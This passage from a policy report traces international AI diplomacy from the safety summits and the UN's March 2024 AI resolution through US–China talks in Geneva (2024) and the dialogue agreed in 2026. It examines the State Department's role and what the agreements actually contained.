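The State Department's contribution is less visible. The department co-hosted the meeting, and Blinken called the network a "cornerstone" of international work on AI safety. At the same time, Commerce's institute set up a task force to test models for national security risks. The departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health joined it, but the State Department did not. This suggests that State acted as a convener while Commerce led the technical work. S/TECH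 does not appear in either Commerce document or in TIME magazine's report of the meeting.

### Did the summits achieve anything?

Supporters point first to the new institutes. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) argued that Bletchley had established the idea of an AI safety institute and that Seoul had turned it into an international effort. By then Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own institutes. The summits also spread a common vocabulary. The companies' Seoul commitments define frontier AI in nearly the same way as governments had at Bletchley.

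Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attended Bletchley and thought the relationships formed there mattered as much as the texts. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), he called the summit "a major diplomatic breakthrough". Carnegie had advised the British on the summit, so he was not a neutral judge. He also wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed a commitment to test models before release, but the official testing statement does not include any of the four.

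China did sign the Bletchley Declaration. That was still significant, because China and the United States had endorsed the same description of AI's dangers. Center argued for this kind of engagement at an event in February 2024, saying that the two countries shared an interest in managing AI's risks. In Nextgov's *US has shared AI security interests with ‘every country around the world’* (2024), he described an emerging global consensus "at least at the architectural level", though he expected countries to write different laws.

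Critics were more concerned that these promises were voluntary. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to pre-release testing of their models had not yet given Britain's institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted legislation to follow the summit agreements, PoliticsHome (2024) reported. Bengio welcomed the companies' Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor (2024) that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

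The institutes' access to models did improve. Just before the San Francisco meeting, the American and British institutes published early findings from their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TIME reported their conclusion that the model's safeguards could be "routinely circumvented". Voluntary testing could therefore find serious weaknesses, but the summit texts had not required Anthropic to submit the model or act on the results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the meeting that testing should be mandatory.

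The most practical work also had few participants. Only ten countries and the EU backed the testing statement and the plan for a network, and China backed neither. In a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting, Senator Chuck Schumer said the Chinese Communist Party must not be allowed to "write the rules of the road". It is hard to see how a network with that aim could have included China, whose companies were building some of the models that most needed testing.

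### Paris, Delhi and the network after 2024

The United States changed course at the third summit, in Paris in February 2025. About 60 states agreed to a declaration, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it, according to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a repost of a newspaper report. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned Europe against "overly precautionary" rules.

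In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a later update to BABL AI's *U.S. Vice President Announces AI Initiatives* (2023). The international network shifted towards technical evaluation in December 2025, according to an update to Werner's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Unveils AI Safety Goals at AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

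The summit series continued in Delhi in 2026, but by that summer governments were also addressing AI in several rival forums. In June, at a summit on the Pax Silica supply-chain partnership, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

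Testing before release continued after the Biden administration. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to those Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2024. In June, Trump ordered a separate voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. He put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear whether the new scheme would be connected to CAISI's testing.

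## The UN resolution of March 2024 and the Geneva talks with China

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. The United States had proposed it, and China was among the co-sponsors. Less than two months later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on the risks of AI. S/TECH's part in the resolution is unclear, but both governments named its acting head as a leader of the talks.

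### Why Washington went to the General Assembly

Seven countries and the EU had negotiated the G7 code, and 28 countries had joined the Bletchley Declaration. Most of the UN's 193 members had taken part in neither. The Biden administration turned to the UN after critics complained that earlier AI agreements had left out developing countries, according to Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024).

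In Axios' *Scoop: U.S. is leading "AI for good" push at UN* (2023), American diplomats said they chose the General Assembly over the much smaller Security Council to involve countries beyond the major powers. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said in a White House statement that the aim had been "a truly global conversation".

The administration was also competing for influence. Data Center Knowledge described the resolution as an attempt to assert American leadership on AI when the EU was well ahead of Congress in making laws. China had invested heavily in developing countries, and a resolution about sharing the benefits of AI gave the United States something to offer them too.

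Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) reports that a senior official told reporters the resolution, like the G7 code, built on the companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023. The wording partly supports this. The G7 ministers had copied the companies' promise to publish their models' capabilities and limits. The Assembly borrowed from the same phrase but changed a promise by developers to disclose information into a general aim of public education, encouraging governments to raise public awareness of AI's "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate civil use".

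### Three months of negotiation

The United States circulated a first draft of the resolution on 13 December 2023. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, told Axios that she had the "crazily ambitious" goal of winning over all 193 members. Kenya, Chile and some EU countries supported the draft early on. Thomas-Greenfield approached the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, herself.

The talks took more than 40 hours of formal sessions. US diplomats said they had accepted comments and changes from 120 countries, according to Axios' *Scoop: U.S. wins China's support on AI human rights vote*.

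Axios obtained the December draft and summarised it. The version that the United States and its partners submitted on 11 March, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), was milder in several places:

- In December, the United States wanted the Assembly to condemn misuse of AI that undermines peace and human rights. In March, the Assembly only recognised that improper or malicious use poses risks.
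- The December draft committed governments to offering "human decision-making alternatives" to people whom an AI system had harmed. By March this was one optional example of human oversight, "where appropriate and relevant".
- The December draft encouraged big technology companies and rich countries to pay for AI development in poorer ones. The March version has a broader appeal for financing, addressed to governments and "other stakeholders".

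Some of these differences may come from Axios' paraphrase, but they all point the same way.

Diplomats told Axios that developing countries had won new language on threats to jobs, and on electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access to AI. The resolution does encourage research on how AI affects labour markets and support for workers who lose out, especially in the poorest countries. But it never mentions electricity or broadband, referring only to "digital infrastructure connectivity" and to "major structural impediments" that keep poor countries from using new technologies. MIA's *UN General Assembly passes first artificial intelligence resolution* (2024) reports that the Assembly accepted the March draft without further amendments, so the diplomats' account probably reflects what developing countries requested more closely than what the resolution says.

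A senior American official admitted to "lots of heated conversations" with Russia, China and Cuba, and said negotiators had "generally" included most of the edits those governments suggested. The official did not say what the edits were, and no known source lists them.

The resolution's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI may have come from China. China used almost the same words in its own UN resolution that July, and its ambassador then cited them against American investment restrictions. But China also copied other passages from the March text, including the opening pledge to bridge "digital divides", so it may have taken this phrase from there too.

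The number of co-sponsors grew quickly in the days before adoption. The draft of 11 March lists more than 50 governments, including the United States, Brazil and South Africa but not China. The *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 60 by 14 March. PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution* (2024) gives 123 a week later, while the Khaleej Times reported 122, "China and 121 other nations". China therefore seems to have signed up only once the text was final.

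The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, without a vote, so the Khaleej Times was wrong to report that Russia and China voted in favour. No member objected strongly enough to ask for a vote, though some governments may have disliked parts of the text.

### What the resolution contains

The resolution covers only AI systems "in the non-military domain". An official told Roll Call that the administration had decided to address military uses separately. The United States was already promoting its own political declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

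Much of the resolution is about development. The Assembly called on governments to help poorer countries with training, digital infrastructure, research funding and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", a condition that leaves companies and governments free to refuse.

The strongest passage concerns human rights. The Assembly called on all states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to those rights. Then come seventeen measures that it merely encouraged, among them:

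- finding and reducing risks before an AI system goes into use
- letting users and outsiders report flaws, misuse and incidents
- watermarks or labels for AI-generated content, "where technically feasible and appropriate"
- safeguards for privacy and copyright
- checks for bias in training data
- AI systems that preserve linguistic and cultural diversity.

Several of these resemble actions in the G7 code. The resolution omits the code's list of severe dangers to test for, and the nearest equivalent is a brief reference to accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". The United States gained well over a hundred supporters between the G7 and the UN, but the UN text dealt much less with the risks of the most advanced models.

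General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, and this one has no means of enforcement. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal analysis published on behalf of the American Society of International Law, pointed out that the resolution also does not start work on a treaty or propose an international body for AI. According to the analysis, the resolution is original in the way it links AI safety to sustainable development, with broad support.

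Governments could therefore sponsor the resolution without giving up much. Roll Call doubted that it would affect China's reported use of AI against its Uyghur minority. The Assembly also accepted that countries would follow "their distinct national regulatory and governance approaches", which China could read as permission to keep its rule that chatbots must reflect "core socialist values".

### The visible American roles

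Thomas-Greenfield and the US Mission in New York led the work in public. When she introduced the draft in the Assembly, she said the United States had engaged with more than 120 countries on it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. She had spent the months since December seeking China's support. Her staff used AI to search UN proposals for wording that authoritarian governments preferred. She told Axios that the search took minutes, whereas dozens of people used to read documents "all night long".

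Seth Center, then S/TECH's deputy envoy, discussed the resolution at an event in February 2024, while it was being negotiated. He confirmed that the United States was taking part, Nextgov reported, and said the resolution would bring more countries into the conversation about AI standards. He described it as the next stage of a strategy that had started with domestic policy and expanded "geometrically" abroad. In these remarks, he did not mention any role of his own in the negotiations.

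Center also helped explain American policy to foreign diplomats. A few days before the vote, the State Department invited ambassadors and their deputies from 90 countries to a briefing on AI. According to CDT, a digital rights group whose chief executive also took part, Center spoke on a panel with Ben Buchanan, the White House's adviser on AI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the head of Commerce's AI safety institute, and Blinken spoke later. The negotiators had probably finished the text by then. The briefing may have helped attract some of the late co-sponsors, though CDT did not describe that as its purpose.

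None of the official statements or news reports about the resolution credits S/TECH with drafting or negotiating it. The anonymous "senior administration officials" who briefed reporters could have come from any of several agencies. Within the State Department, CDP is at least as likely as S/TECH to have been involved, because Daniel Oates's team there dealt with the UN. S/TECH may well have commented on drafts, as an office with its mandate normally would, but there is no public evidence that it did.

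### The Geneva talks of 14 May 2024

S/TECH's role in Geneva is much clearer. Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023 that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to the White House readout, Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and Center, by then acting special envoy, led the American delegation. Officials from the White House, the State Department and Commerce went with them.

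The Chinese Foreign Ministry's own readout, translated by the blog Geopolitechs, names the same two Americans as co-chairs but lists Center first. Their Chinese counterpart was Yang Tao, head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Yang was a regional diplomat rather than a technology specialist, which suggests that Beijing treated the meeting as largely about relations with the United States. Four other government bodies, including the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, also sent people, as did a Communist Party foreign affairs office.

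| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Topics | Each side's approach to AI safety and managing risk | AI risks, global governance and other concerns |
| Benefits | AI can help rich and poor countries develop, if it is safe, secure and trustworthy | AI should put people first and serve good ends |
| International rules | Keep building a global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The UN should lead, and countries should form a widely accepted framework and standards |
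| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure on China over AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what Biden and Xi had agreed |

The two governments agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks. Each reported its own complaint but not the other's. Neither announced an agreement, a joint project or a date for another meeting. The Americans did not mention the UN, although they used the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" from the resolution that China had co-sponsored in March.

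Geopolitechs concluded that there was "very limited consensus". Manoj Harjani was more positive in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary for RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. He argued that neither side had expected results and that the meeting mattered as a precedent. He thought American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and other technology to China, would be a lasting obstacle. The Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, had officials in the room. Center and Chhabra could hardly have negotiated over the controls in talks about safety.

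Harjani suggested that future talks focus on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Biden and Xi agreed on that principle when they met in Lima in November 2024. But no second round of the Geneva talks is known to have taken place before Biden left office in January 2025.

### How far the consensus went

China followed the March resolution with one of its own, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July 2024, with American support and more than 140 sponsors. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) presents the two resolutions as evidence that the rivals were cooperating on first steps. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role".

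At the same press conference, Fu attacked a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said it would divide the world's AI standards. He also said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, the position it had taken in Geneva. In 2024 the United States and China thus agreed that AI should be safe and that poorer countries should share in it, but disagreed about who should make the rules and whether China should have access to American technology and capital.

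In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to bring AI under central control. In November, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States and Russia opposed two resolutions on the military use of AI, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare 2025). By contrast, when Thomas-Greenfield presented the March 2024 resolution, she said that the talks behind it could be a model for discussions of military AI, according to Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

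The clearest break came in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The panel had no regulatory power, so the administration was objecting even to a modest UN role. Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US Mission, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", Newsday reported. Two years earlier, the United States had proposed a resolution that acknowledged the UN's unique contribution to "reaching global consensus" on AI.

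### Talks with China in 2026

The same administration reopened direct talks with Beijing. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

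The White House said that Trump and Xi had both accepted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American spokesman for the new dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government reported anything this specific from Geneva. Ten days later, he said Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military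 decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is Bessent's account.

In Shenzhen, Trump also repeated his opposition to global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

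Two days before that meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No known report confirms that the dialogue itself took place in November.
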